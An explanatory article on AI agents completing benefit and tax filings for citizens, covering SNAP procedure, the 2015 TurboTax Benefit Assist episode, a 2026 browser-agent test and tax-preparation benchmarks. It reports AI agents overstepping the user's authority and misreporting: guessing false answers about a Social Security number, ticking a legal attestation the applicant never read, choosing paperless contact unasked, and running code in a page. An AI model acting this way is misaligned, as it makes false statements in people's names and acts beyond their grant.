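# AI agents acting for citizens in dealings with government agencies

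## How a citizen's dealings with an agency work, and where an AI agent enters

People make most of their requests to government through a filing, such as a benefit claim, a tax return or a permit application. The person finds out what they are entitled to, proves who they are, states some facts, provides supporting documents and signs the filing. A government body, the agency, then decides. Help with this used to come from relatives, charity workers and accountants, and later from form-filling software. A newer kind of help is the consumer agent, an AI system that a citizen chooses and runs to carry out tasks such as filling in and sending official forms. Given an instruction like "apply for food assistance for me", it can look for the right website, work out the steps and take them.

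Filings have legal consequences. An applicant can lose a benefit, or be told to repay it, because of a wrong figure. The rules on who may sign a filing and who is responsible for mistakes were written when every helper was human.

Researchers in public administration call the effort a filing requires of the citizen "administrative burden". Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided it into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the work of filling in forms, supplying documents and answering the agency's demands. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. Moynihan and colleagues considered some of this burden justified, since a benefit for poor households needs some way of telling who is poor. But burden also reduces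 take-up. They put take-up at close to 100% for universal US programmes such as Social Security pensions, and at about two-thirds of eligible people for food assistance (both figures are now well over a decade old). Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue on the subject, argued that burdens both result from inequality and contribute to it.

### A food-assistance claim from start to finish

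The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) is a federal programme that the states run. Suppose a cleaner with two children loses half her hours at work and might qualify for it.

She has to learn that first. Moynihan and colleagues cite research in which about half of eligible people not receiving SNAP believed they were ineligible. An agent can compare her pay slips with the income limits, explain the rules in plain language, or run on a schedule and alert her when a change in her circumstances makes her eligible for a new benefit. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, matched agent capabilities to each type of burden and consider learning costs the ones agents reduce most directly.

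Next she proves who she is. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the compilation of US federal rules, she may file in person, by mail, online or through an authorized representative. Giving household members' Social Security numbers is voluntary, but the agency will deny benefits to any member who does not provide one. An agent can type in the numbers and upload a photograph of her driving licence. It cannot and should not take her place when the website matches her face to that licence, because the check is meant to establish that she is there.

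Next she has to report who lives with her, what they earn and what rent they pay. This is compliance work, and language models are good at much of it, but they also tend to guess when information is missing. Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, reports in *How should AI agents help people manage benefits? (Part 2)* that agents it tried on SNAP forms entered some facts wrongly and accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. Propel also points out that many questions on SNAP forms have no bearing on eligibility, so a user may reasonably skip some and must look closely at others. An agent that treats every question the same way will not help her decide which to skip and which to check.

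Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a household may file at once with a form containing only a name, an address and a signature. An AI agent that waits to file until every field is complete delays the claim for no legal reason.

An agent can find the pay slips and the lease needed as evidence, convert them to the right format and attach them. To do so, it needs access to her files or email, which also contain a lot of unrelated information.

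She then attests, by signing or ticking a box, that the filing is true and that she accepts the legal consequences. For SNAP, one adult member of the household certifies the information under penalty of perjury, including what the form contains about each applicant's citizenship or immigration status. An agent can technically tick this box as easily as any other. Propel's rule for this stage is "assist, don't sign", but it would let an agent tick a legal acknowledgment as long as the user also sees the complete text, though the user may not read it.

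While the agency considers the claim, it may interview her or ask for more papers, and she can lose a valid claim by missing a letter. According to Propel, 17 million people lost Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for procedural reasons when states resumed eligibility checks after the pandemic. An agent can track deadlines, check the case's status, draft replies and keep a history of the case so that she doesn't have to explain it again to each official.

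That relieves some of the psychological cost, and the privacy of asking a machine may also help. Adobe's *The new tax assistant* (2026), a survey of US workers, found that 83% of those who planned to use AI for their taxes meant to ask it questions too embarrassing for a human adviser. Stigma is harder to reduce, because software that fills in a form faster doesn't stop others from seeing a person use the benefit. In a survey that Moynihan and colleagues cite, 27% of people who probably qualified for food stamps said they would not apply, and many of them disliked depending on government or being watched as they paid with food stamps.

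If the agency refuses her claim or pays too little, she can ask in writing to see her case file. The federal rules, as published by Lexaris, give the same right to her authorized representative or a "person acting on [the household's] behalf". An AI agent can draft the request and compare the file with what she sent. She can also appeal through a fair hearing. The agency may first offer an informal conference with a supervisor, but the hearing rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, make the conference optional for her and require the hearing to go ahead unless she withdraws her request in writing. An error can also lead the agency to pay her too much. If it claims the money back, it may pass the details on her application to other public bodies and to private debt collectors.

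### Signing in, and acting for someone else

The cleaner must pass several separate checks to reach her claim, though people often call them all "identity". Identity proofing is the first check that an account belongs to a particular real person. The state's website does this by comparing her licence with official records before it opens the account. Authentication happens at each later sign-in, when she enters a password and a code from her phone to show that she is the account's holder. Authorization determines what a signed-in user or agent may do. For example, the cleaner may read and change her own claim but not her sister's.

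If she wants help, she must authorize someone or something else to do stated acts for her, which is called delegation. The limits of that authority (which acts, which data, for how long) are its scope. A sensible scope might let her agent upload pay slips and read the agency's letters until the claim is decided, but not sign anything or change the bank account that receives the benefit.

If the benefits website has no way to record such a grant, the cleaner can only give the agent her password or let it work in a browser where she has already signed in. Either way, the agent impersonates her, because it uses her sign-in and the agency sees only her. The website then lets the agent do everything she could do herself, and the limits on the grant exist only in her instructions to the agent. Researchers have proposed credentials that would carry the grant to the agency along with the filing.

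Setting the scope is hard even with a good place to store it, because few people can foresee what an agent will run into. Ad Hoc's *Designing for delegation*, an article by a firm that builds digital services for government, suggests asking people about concrete situations instead of giving them abstract settings. In its example, an agent renewing a business licence discovers that the owner's address has changed. The owner chooses in advance whether the agent should stop and ask, prepare the update but confirm it first, or make the change and finish the renewal on its own. Ad Hoc would add a log of every action and buttons to pause the agent or reverse what it did. Those controls work better for an address change than for an attestation, because the cleaner could correct a false statement later but would already have made it under penalty of perjury.

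### Assisters, preparers and representatives

Agencies have long dealt with human helpers, whom Propel sorts into three roles by their legal liability. An assister explains the programme, helps gather documents and may prepare the application, but has no legal liability. SNAP outreach workers and volunteers in VITA, a free tax-help programme, are assisters. A preparer is liable for what they submit. Propel's examples are tax return preparers and the navigators and brokers who help people enrol in health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. A representative acts fully in the applicant's place and, according to Propel, takes on the legal risk of doing so. The authorized representative who can file the cleaner's SNAP claim has this role.

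Propel concludes that an AI agent should be an assister, because an agent cannot incur liability under current US law. That is a reasonable starting point, but the company that sells the agent can incur liability, and it could in principle accept a preparer's responsibility for what the agent submits.

Even when a helper is liable, the person helped may be liable too. The notice on the SNAP application warns of claims "against your household", and the household's details go to the collectors. Julie Siegel, a former deputy chief of staff at the US Treasury, says in CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* that individuals alone are responsible for the accuracy of their tax returns, and that a taxpayer misled by a chatbot is left "holding the bag". Shibu (2026), in *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes*, describes a similar case, in which a chatbot assured a taxpayer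 that cryptocurrency income under $3,000 did not have to be reported, and the US tax authority, the IRS, disagreed.

### Chatbots, browser agents and filing software

The mistakes an AI system can make on someone's behalf depend a good deal on whether and how it contacts the agency.

A chatbot that only gives advice does not perform official acts. America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026 with Google as its technology partner, answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility from more than 29,000 official sources. According to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026), users can also upload a federal agency's letter and ask about it, but the system cannot yet submit applications or handle renewals. The cleaner could use it to learn what SNAP requires, but she would have to do every official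 act herself.

An agent that drives a browser uses the agency's website as a citizen would, by reading the page, clicking and typing. It needs no cooperation from the agency, which makes it easy to adopt and hard to govern. Schmitz and colleagues note that complicated sign-in procedures can still stop such agents, and that a filing made with an agent's help may look identical to one a person made alone if the form has only short or fixed fields.

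Software that files through an official interface sends structured data through a channel the agency has built for programs, as commercial tax software does when it transmits a return. The agency can identify which product sent the filing, test that product beforehand and block it if it goes wrong. Many benefits have no such channel. An AI agent could use either route, so what the agency can see depends more on the route than on the agent's skill at filling in forms.

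### How many people use AI for official business

About half of US adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). About 1% of requests to Google's Gemini concern government, according to Schmitz and colleagues, who cite *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 14.65 million interactions from two weeks in April 2026. That is still a great many requests, as the Gemini app alone has more than 900 million monthly users. In the US, government and civic matters take up almost twenty times as large a share of non-work AI conversations as of people's time. Around half of these conversations happen outside office hours.

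Those numbers are less reliable than they look. Iscenko and colleagues counted conversations and could not observe whether anyone later filed anything. They also relied on automatic sorting, which put about 73% of test clusters in the right broad category of non-work activity.

*4 ways Gemini makes administrative chores quick and easy*, a Google blog post (Armstrong, 2026), breaks down the government-related use. Licences, fines, fees and taxes make up 40.1% of it, civic obligations such as voting and jury duty 26%, government services 16.5% and social services 15.4%. If the 15.4% and the 1% are calculated on the same base, roughly one Gemini request in 650 concerns the kind of help the cleaner is seeking.

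Surveys disagree on how many people use AI for their taxes. Adobe, which sells an AI assistant for documents, found that 26% of US workers used or planned to use AI for the returns they filed in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. The press repeated this figure widely, but Adobe's sample of 1,010 full-time workers was unusual in that 40% filed as freelancers or entrepreneurs. In that group, 31% planned to use AI, compared with 22% of ordinary employees. MyChesCo's *Survey Finds AI Use in Taxes Rising but Privacy Concerns Persist* reports a survey of 2,001 people by the data company Qlik, in which only 11% of those required to file had used AI for tax help or planned to. Among people aged 55 and over, the figure was 2%. Qlik's survey is probably the better guide to the whole population, since it was not restricted to full-time workers. A third survey, reported in The Tax Adviser's *AI loses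 ground to pros* (2026), found that 37% of respondents would consider trusting AI over hiring a tax professional, down from 43% in 2025.

"Using AI to file" usually means using it for only part of the task. Shibu describes a consultant who had Claude turn his tax documents into a spreadsheet, which he checked and sent to his accountant, and a Boston man who used ChatGPT to estimate the tax due on an investment account. Schmitz and colleagues found the same pattern in surges of demand that officials and others attribute to AI. People had a model write the text and handled the rest of the process by hand. Agents navigating official websites on their own were "not yet evident", though agencies would also find such filings the hardest to notice.

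Some agencies expect this to change. At a September conference reported in Information Age's *'Can you do my tax?'* (2026), Mark Sawade, chief information officer of the Australian Taxation Office, predicted that people will eventually tell a personal agent to fill in their tax return and leave it to deal with the government's own agents. He thought his agency was a long way from ready for this. Jonathon Thorpe, deputy chief executive of Services Australia, which pays benefits, said the "plumbing" for agents' identity does not exist yet. He also wondered what government's responsibility would be if a citizen set up an agent without proper limits.

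The cleaner's claim raises the same questions on a smaller scale. Who may act for her, and within what limits? How can the agency know who is behind the filing? If the filing or the decision is wrong, who finds the error, corrects it and bears the cost?

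## Food-assistance applications: TurboTax in 2015 and browser agents in 2026

About 36 million Americans receive SNAP benefits, Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, states deny one in three applicants because they didn't complete the application process, rather than because they were found ineligible.

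States also pay wrong amounts. The national payment error rate, which combines overpayments and underpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, and most of the errors were unintentional. Blake explains that under President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the benefits themselves. States therefore have a financial interest in applicants, or their software, filling in the form accurately.

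### Benefit Assist

States have dealt before with software that files SNAP applications. At the start of 2015, Intuit added a feature called Benefit Assist to its tax program, TurboTax, and offered it to the 30 million people who filed with the program. These users had already entered their income and dependants, which is much of what a SNAP application needs. Benefit Assist screened them for eligibility and, according to HHS, the federal health department, let them submit an application using that tax information.

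The software filled in the state's own paper form, the user signed on screen with a mouse or finger, and Intuit faxed the completed form to the state. Propel reports that Intuit also named itself as the authorized representative on these applications, without coordinating with the states. Federal guidance from that winter covers the applicant's signature but doesn't mention the designation, so this detail relies on Propel's account, written more than a decade later.

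The faxes began arriving in North Carolina on 9 January, according to *DSS Director Call* (2015), a set of slides from the state's health and human services department. Counties there received more than 12,000. Propel says some of the applications states received contained only special characters and symbols.

The USDA's Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of SNAP, learned of the feature when states began asking about applications they had already received. (The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, now lists the agency as the Food and Nutrition Administration.) It first advised states by email, then issued a memo on 27 February, *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015). States had to process any Intuit application on a state form with a name, an address and a signature, within the usual deadlines. Some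 states had pointed out that the instructions page or the voter registration form was missing, but the agency replied that they could not refuse an application for that reason. It also treated the on-screen signature as ink on paper.

For forms that contained only symbols, the officials referred states to their existing procedures. If a name, address or signature was missing, they urged states to contact the applicant and offer another way to apply. But a caseworker could not tell from a page of symbols whom to contact, though Intuit may have known whose application it was. The family might well have believed it had applied and waited for an answer.

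States also questioned whether the scheme was legal. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service told them that it had no authority to make Intuit change or stop the scheme, because Intuit was a third party. It could only pass on the states' complaints and ask for improvements. The minimal requirements for a valid application protect people who need food quickly, since they can set a filing date before gathering their documents. In 2015 those requirements also let a company send counties thousands of applications that they had no right to refuse.

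Intuit stopped sending applications on 30 January. The state's letters in North Carolina DHHS's *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015) describe a call on 2 February in which Intuit agreed to keep the process switched off for several weeks and let the state review the new version first. Four days later, state officials found that Intuit had turned it back on without telling them. It now sent users to ePASS, the state's own online application. Propel, however, describes the 30 January stop as the end of the system.

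The link was an improvement because applicants now typed their answers into a form the state controlled. But Benefit Assist still told users how much SNAP they could expect, and the amounts appeared to be wrong. A likely reason is that a tax return covers the previous year, while SNAP depends on a household's current income. According to early feedback from counties, some families already on SNAP believed the software's figure over their caseworker's and applied again to get it. The state had to add a notice to ePASS telling them not to reapply.

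Counties paid for the extra work. In a letter of 18 February, North Carolina DHHS (2015) acknowledged the added administrative expense and said staff would collect figures on it, partly to prepare for updates to the legislature. Officials had also feared that other claims would be delayed. By the end of March, 617 SNAP applications were overdue statewide, compared with around 820,000 SNAP payments made each month, so the counties seem to have handled most of the extra work.

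Early in 2016, Intuit asked North Carolina if it could resume faxing, and the state refused. Intuit then told the federal government that it would discontinue Benefit Assist on 2 May (North Carolina DHHS, *Social Services Monthly Updates*, 2016). That October, Intuit released the code for free so that states and charities could build on it.

A decade earlier, a similar project by another tax company, H&R Block, had started more smoothly. H&R Block wanted to hand out food stamp applications in its California offices and needed the form in a layout its computers could produce. The California Department of Social Services approved the revised forms and sent copies to the counties, so the counties knew the applications were coming and what they would look like. H&R Block gave its customers the contact details of their county office.

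### Two browser agents try the form

A browser agent works through a state's regular online application, so it doesn't need a fax line or a special form. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes a 2026 test in which the company asked two agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to fill in California's and Florida's online applications. The testers used new accounts on the top-tier plans, turned off memory and personalization, and wrote short, plain requests.

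The testers invented an applicant, Jane Smith, and gave the agents nine facts about her: her name, address, date of birth, phone number, email address, rent, income, living situation and bank balance. She was single, lived alone, had no income, paid $1,000 a month in rent from savings and had $5,000 in her checking account. The testers told the agents to fill in the application but not submit it.

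Propel calls this an exploratory test and says it was not a proper reproducible evaluation. It published no scores and no count of attempts. The household was also about as simple as a SNAP household can be. A family with children, irregular wages or a non-citizen member would have given the agents many more chances to go wrong. (Tax returns, which have a correct figure for each line, are easier to score, and researchers have tested AI systems on them more rigorously.)

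Claude turned down the request "Apply for food stamps for me" but agreed when the testers asked for help filling in the application. ChatGPT started at once, found the site and paused to ask whether the user wanted to sign in. Each agent found the right official website and programme, although neither site uses the words "food stamps". Claude had first landed on a different site, GetCalFresh, and was still confused about which site it was on after moving to the state's own.

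The agents entered most of the nine facts correctly. ChatGPT stopped to confirm the apartment number, and both agents worked out a zip code that the testers had left out. Claude contradicted itself on marital status, though the testers had written "single" and both forms offered that answer.

The agents' handling of the phone number was more worrying. The testers had mistyped it with eleven digits. ChatGPT entered the first ten without noticing the problem. Claude noticed the extra digit but still entered the first ten. An agency trying to call Jane Smith for an interview would have reached a wrong number. A human helper who spotted the extra digit would have asked her for the correct number.

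Both agents generally guessed when they had no information. Propel considers many of the guesses statistically reasonable but objects to any guess that could affect eligibility or the benefit amount. The answers about her Social Security number were worse than guesses because neither agent had any basis for them. The testers hadn't supplied a number, but ChatGPT wrote that she didn't have one and would provide it later, and Claude stated that she had applied for one and was waiting for it.

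Propel attributes this to the agents' conflicting instructions to finish the job and to stay away from sensitive data. Whatever the cause, the caseworker would have received a false statement on a point that can lead to a household member losing benefits. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Online Application Review Results and Action Items* (2010) had already singled out citizenship, immigration status and Social Security numbers for closer examination in online applications.

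The agents also made choices for her. Both signed her up for paperless communication, ChatGPT because it was "eco-friendly" and Claude because it took "paperless" to mean email notifications. A person who seldom checks her email could miss a deadline. Both also ticked the box confirming that she had read the Statement of Understanding, the form's legal terms.

At the document stage, ChatGPT uploaded a screenshot of a bank statement but didn't comment on its contents. Claude couldn't upload the screenshot, but it read the image and pointed out that the balance differed from the one on the application, a discrepancy that a tired applicant could easily miss.

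Neither agent got through the whole form within an hour without help. ChatGPT was slow and went in loops after clicking the wrong things. Claude got stuck on a dropdown menu in the Florida form and tried to get past it by running its own code in the page, which froze, so the testers had to start again. The agents could at least pause and go back. When the testers announced a bathroom break, Claude reminded them that the session would expire after 15 minutes.

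OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but there appears to be no published repeat of the test with any of them. The one-hour result may already be out of date, because better models tend to overcome problems like dropdown menus and stray clicks. It is harder to predict whether they will still guess. Claude had already found the error in the phone number when it entered a wrong one, so being better at finding errors would not have helped. Whether an agent guesses depends on how readily its developer has trained it to stop and ask.

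### Who may represent a claimant

Intuit's reported decision to name itself as authorized representative would conflict with most SNAP rules today. The State of Connecticut's *Authorized Representatives (A-Rep) and Authorized Shoppers*, which cites the federal regulation, requires a representative to be at least 18, live outside the household, know the household's situation and have its written authorization. Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' *Authorized Representative* (2024) sets nearly the same requirements, with exceptions for staff of treatment centres and some group homes. The State of Colorado's *Code of Colorado Regulations* requires "a person" who knows enough about the household. Neither a software company nor an AI agent qualifies, because the company is not an adult and the agent is not a person in law.

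The rules in Texas are less clear. The state's health and human services commission lets applicants in all its programmes name "a person or organization" as their representative, but it also requires the representative to be an adult who is informed about the household (Texas HHSC, 2025). An organization presumably has to act through an adult member of staff.

Texas also has a procedure for unverified representatives, which is roughly what Intuit would have been. The agency writes to both the household and the proposed representative, asking for a form signed by both. If it doesn't receive the completed form by the deadline, it recognises no representative.

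Medicaid is more open to companies. The federal Medicaid rule, CMS's *42 C.F.R. § 435.923*, requires states to let people designate "an individual or organization" as their representative. The State of Indiana's *Authorized Representatives* places no restrictions on who may serve, and any employee of the chosen organization can act for the client. The company behind an AI agent could therefore become a Medicaid representative in Indiana if it accepted the duties, which include keeping the client's information confidential and being familiar with the case.

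Someone at the company would still have to sign. Indiana requires both the client and the representative to sign. The *Code of Maryland Regulations* requires a staff member or volunteer of the organization to sign an agreement to follow the federal rules.

Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, recognises only individuals as representatives, not firms. A claimant may appoint a lawyer, or someone else of good character who can give valuable help with the claim. Similarly, a taxpayer who grants power of attorney on IRS Form 2848 must name individuals with the right to practise before the agency, such as lawyers and accountants. A taxpayer can use a separate form, the 8821, to let a company receive their records, but not argue their case.

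SNAP generally requires a representative to be human, and Social Security and the IRS always do. Medicaid will accept a company, but none of the four has a provision for software acting as the representative.

Making the company a representative would also give the applicant only limited protection. At least in Georgia and Colorado, the household is liable for SNAP overpayments caused by a representative's mistake, contrary to Propel's view that representatives take on the legal risk. A Georgia representative who knowingly gives false information loses the role for a year, but the household still owes the money.

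Indiana's Medicaid rules make representatives responsible for the accuracy of what they provide, but clients who use a representative face the same penalties and possible prosecution as clients who represent themselves. If the cleaner wanted an AI company to cover a repayment that its agent had caused, she would need a contract requiring it to do so.

She would also hand over a lot of control. In Texas, a verified representative can sign applications and renewals, choose a health plan and see all the benefit information on the case. If the applicant and representative share a mailing address, the agency sends its letters only to the representative. MassLegalServices' *Helping agency vs. an Authorized Representative*, a guidance page for people who assist SNAP applicants, warns against confusing a helper with a representative.

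Some states let households grant narrower authority, which would suit an agent better. A household in Georgia can let a representative file the application but not attend the interview, or report changes but not buy food with the benefits. Indiana accepts spoken permission that lasts for a single phone call. A state could apply these limits on human helpers to software too.

States have some experience with mass representation too. If an employer of farm workers represents five or more SNAP households, Georgia may check that the households asked for the help freely, that the employer has described their circumstances correctly and that they are getting the right amount. Oregon bars anyone who may have a conflict of interest from serving as a representative, according to the Oregon Department of Human Services. An AI company would reach five households almost immediately, and a state might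 reasonably ask how else it makes money from its users, since that could create a conflict of interest.

### Signing the form

The 2015 federal memo accepted Intuit's applications because the applicants had signed them. Officials described a person signing by moving a mouse or finger. A browser agent can send the agency an identical signature or ticked box.

Signature rules do little to prevent this because they mostly cover which signatures are acceptable and how they reach the agency. Indiana, for instance, accepts DocuSign and Adobe Acrobat signatures on its representative form but rejects a name typed in a script font in Microsoft Word. An agent with access to the applicant's DocuSign account would meet that standard.

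In Propel's test, the agents ticked a box declaring that Jane Smith had read a legal statement, which she had not. A real applicant would have asked the agent to fill in the form containing that box, but would not have given it permission to lie for her. Because the declaration would have come from her account during a task she had requested, the agency would have good reason to treat it as hers, and she would have trouble showing that she never saw it.

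A good human helper would turn the screen round at this point and let the applicant tick the box herself. An agent can likewise stop at the box and hand control back to her. Claude and ChatGPT were both able to pause for the user in the test, so whether they do so here depends on how their makers design them.

### Agents as assisters

To address these problems, Propel proposes treating agents as assisters, because agents cannot be liable themselves and assisters have worked well in public programmes for decades. It sets out four principles. States should be able to identify and track cases in which an AI agent helped, and the agent should not impersonate the user. The agent should not sign or accept legal terms unless the user also sees the full text. The user should keep control of her own account and be able to withdraw the agent's access without losing the account. She should also be able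 to review any information that may affect her eligibility or benefit amount.

Propel has a stake in how this turns out. By its own count, more than a quarter of people with a benefit card use its app, and in *Helping states solve their biggest SNAP & Medicaid challenges* it offers to help states reduce payment errors. Its test found general-purpose agents inadequate, and its article on the test suggests that specialised agents for benefits could do better. Propel would be an obvious company to build one, and it is also helping to write a standard for them. This is a reason to want an independent repeat of the test, but not much reason to doubt the results, which are specific and include several things the agents did well.

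The principles are weakest in their reliance on user review. Propel wants agents to produce carefully pre-filled forms for users to check, as states do when people renew SNAP or Medicaid. But states fill in renewal forms from their own records, while an agent's form can contain guesses that look just like the user's answers. Jane Smith would have had to find the false statement about her Social Security number among dozens of correct entries, in an application she had handed over to avoid the process.

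People also tend to believe the software. The North Carolina families who reapplied in 2015 trusted a tax program's estimate over a caseworker's official decision. Many people would presumably trust a form completed by an agent in the same way.

The review these principles require covers only information that may affect eligibility or the benefit amount, so even an applicant who reads carefully could miss a wrong phone number or an unwanted preference for email over letters. Either can lose her the claim, if the agency can't reach her for an interview or she never opens a request for documents. The review should also cover contact information, which Propel itself says is critical to get right.

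The same difficulty is clearer with the legal text, because an agent can show a user a page of terms but can't make her read it. Human helpers face this too. Colorado tells the head of the household to prepare or review the application whenever possible, even if a representative will attend the interview, and no doubt many people skim it. But a human representative has to know the household's circumstances, so the review is a second check on someone who already knows most of the answers. When an agent guesses at answers, the user's review may be the only check before the form reaches the agency.

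A better safeguard is to ask the user for answers. Answering "Do you have a Social Security number?" takes her a second, and she can't approve a wrong answer by scrolling past it. The agent could leave a question blank when she doesn't know, and mark any answer it took from a document so that she can check it against the original. Answering questions takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, but this is acceptable for a SNAP claim because she can file a nearly empty form first and deal with the rest later.

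Propel's proposal to identify AI-assisted cases looks stronger, and Benefit Assist is the best argument for it. North Carolina knew which applications came from Intuit, so within a month it could count them, identify what was wrong with them and speak to the company by phone. When a browser agent works through the applicant's own account, the state has no such record of where the application came from. Propel says California's site already lets a helper mark an application as AI-assisted, and suggests uploading an explanatory cover page in states whose sites do not.

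Applicants will be reluctant to use such a label if they think it invites suspicion. Propel leaves open whether states should treat AI-assisted cases the same as human-assisted ones. States under pressure to cut their error rates may be tempted to examine AI-assisted cases more closely, and Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that flags potential problems in SNAP cases. A state that wants applicants to use the label honestly would have to promise that the label alone will not delay a claim or count against it.

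## How accurately AI agents prepare tax returns: the TaxLab benchmark

*TaxLab*, a benchmark from DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, measures how well AI agents prepare an individual's US federal income tax return. It also tests whether they ask for missing facts, which the agents in Propel's SNAP test often failed to do.

### How the test works

DAPLab turned federal tax law into 3,142 rules that a computer can run, covering 63 tax issues. Each rule fills in one field on a form and specifies the facts it needs, when it applies and its official source. A certified public accountant checked every rule against its source. In July, DAPLab's *TaxBench* (2026), an earlier plan for the same project, set a target of just over 500 rules, so encoding the law evidently took far more detail than the group expected.

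The deduction for medical and dental costs shows how the rules fit together. Taxpayers who itemise their deductions can subtract medical costs above 7.5% of their adjusted gross income. If a woman with an income of $40,000 paid $5,000 in medical bills, one rule calculates her threshold, $3,000, and another subtracts it from her bills, leaving a deduction of $2,000. Running all the rules on her facts produces a complete return and a record of how each figure was calculated.

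TaxLab has 55 invented cases for the 2025 tax year. An accountant designed ten starting cases, and a language model generated facts about taxpayers that would involve a wide range of tax rules. The correct returns were derived from those rules. The accountant then reviewed all 55 cases and their returns. Two typical cases share only about a fifth of their issues or rules, so an agent can't score well by mastering one kind of taxpayer.

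For each case, the agent has 30 minutes and receives some of the facts, a fixed collection of IRS guidance and a blank workbook for the return. It can get the other facts only from a simulated taxpayer, a program that answers the agent's specific questions but provides no other information. If the woman's insurer had refunded $1,500 of her bills, the correct deduction would be $500, but an agent that didn't ask about insurance would enter $2,000 and have no sign of the error.

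### Results for nine models

DAPLab uses three measures of accuracy:

- Final Return Accuracy is the share of cases in which the final outcome on Form 1040, the main individual return, is correct.
- Compliance Field Accuracy is the share of key fields, which an accountant selected, that are correct.
- Perfect Filing Accuracy is the share of cases in which every key field is correct.

Of the nine models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest Perfect Filing Accuracy, at 64.0%, which means it got at least one key field wrong in more than a third of cases. Claude Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, led on the other two measures, reaching the right final outcome in 81.8% of cases and filling in 91.9% of key fields correctly. With only 55 cases, small differences between models mean little. If the cases were a random sample of returns, chance alone could move a score of 64% by about 13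 points either way.

Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8% of cases but every key field right in at most 64.0%, so in at least one case in six it reached the right outcome with at least one key field wrong. This can happen when a mistake doesn't affect the tax. For instance, an error in the woman's medical deduction makes no difference if she is better off with the standard deduction, a flat amount that most people take instead of itemising. Some mistakes, such as a wrong loss carried forward, don't affect this year's tax but change the tax in a later year.

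The stronger models made most of their errors on a few tax issues, while the weaker ones failed more broadly. Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. No model got more than 91.9% of key fields right, so its average error rate was at least 8.1%. If DAPLab calculated both rates over the same kind of fields, Opus 5.5 got at least two in five of the medical and dental fields wrong.

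Errors like these are easier to guard against than scattered ones. A developer who knows that an agent is weak on medical costs can have it stop when they come up and refer the taxpayer to a person. This would not work for a weak model, because it would have to stop almost everywhere.

Access to the IRS documents raised the Perfect Filing Accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 7.3 percentage points, or four more perfect returns out of 55. The gain is modest but cheap, since the IRS publishes its guidance for free.

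### From correct fields to correct returns

An agent that gets 92% of fields right can still make errors on most returns. If a return has ten key fields, and an error in one doesn't make an error in another more or less likely, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.92 to the power of 10, or about 0.43. About 57 out of 100 such returns would therefore contain at least one error. With twenty key fields, about 81 would.

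Real errors are not independent, and this can greatly change the number of perfect returns. A hundred returns with ten key fields each have 1,000 fields, of which this agent gets 80 wrong. If it makes one error on each of 80 returns, only 20 returns are perfect. If it makes four errors on each of 20 returns, 80 are perfect. The accuracy per field is 92% in both cases, so the number of perfect returns has to be counted directly.

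Tax errors tend to occur together because one wrong figure feeds into others. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, examined 26 tax forms and found that some fields depended on a chain of 30 calculations. The errors of one model, GPT-5.5, were concentrated in the longer chains.

Bunching also makes the average a poor guide for any particular taxpayer. A person with one employer and no unusual deductions probably has a much better than 64% chance of getting a perfect return from Opus 5.5. A person with large medical bills probably has a lower chance, and may need help more.

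AI agents also score higher on parts of a task than on whole tasks in company tax. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) tested agents on 193 research questions, mostly on corporate tax, and marked each answer against a list of requirements. The best model, again Fable 5.1, scored 77.64% with partial credit but met every requirement on only 49.22% of the questions.

### How fast the scores have changed

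In July 2025, the best model on an easier test, *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which got 32.35% of returns and about 81% of lines correct. The test used 51 fairly simple federal returns and gave the models every fact they needed, so they only had to calculate.

Some errors were tiny. For taxable incomes under $100,000, the IRS requires people to look up their tax in a table with $50 steps. Models often applied the percentage rates instead. In one case, Claude Opus 4 calculated a tax of $2,789 when the correct figure from the table was $2,792. When Bock and colleagues allowed a difference of $5 on each line, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 52%.

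Fifteen months later, Han and colleagues tested current models on the benchmark's cases for the 2025 tax year. With web search, GPT-6 got 66% of returns exactly right, twice the best score of 2025. Without it, GPT-6 got 38% right, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 got 40%.

The small improvement in scores without search may understate models' progress, because the two tests covered different tax years and Congress changed several deductions for 2025. A model that learned mostly from older documents would apply the old amounts. The large gain from web search suggests that out-of-date knowledge caused many of the errors, and a consumer agent can easily look up the current rules.

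### A model for the facts and an engine for the calculation

Commercial tax programs calculate tax with an engine, which is conventional code that always gives the same result for the same facts. An AI agent could question the taxpayer, read the documents and pass the facts to such an engine to calculate the tax.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this design on 100 invented cases under nine lightly edited sections of the US tax code. OpenAI's GPT-5, working alone, got 76 right and 24 wrong. In the other set-up, GPT-5 only translated the facts of each case into a formal language, guided by five similar worked cases, and a separate program then applied hand-coded rules. This combination got 86 right and 9 wrong, and gave no answer in the other 5. The rules give the correct tax whenever the facts are correct,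 so GPT-5 almost certainly made the nine errors when translating the facts.

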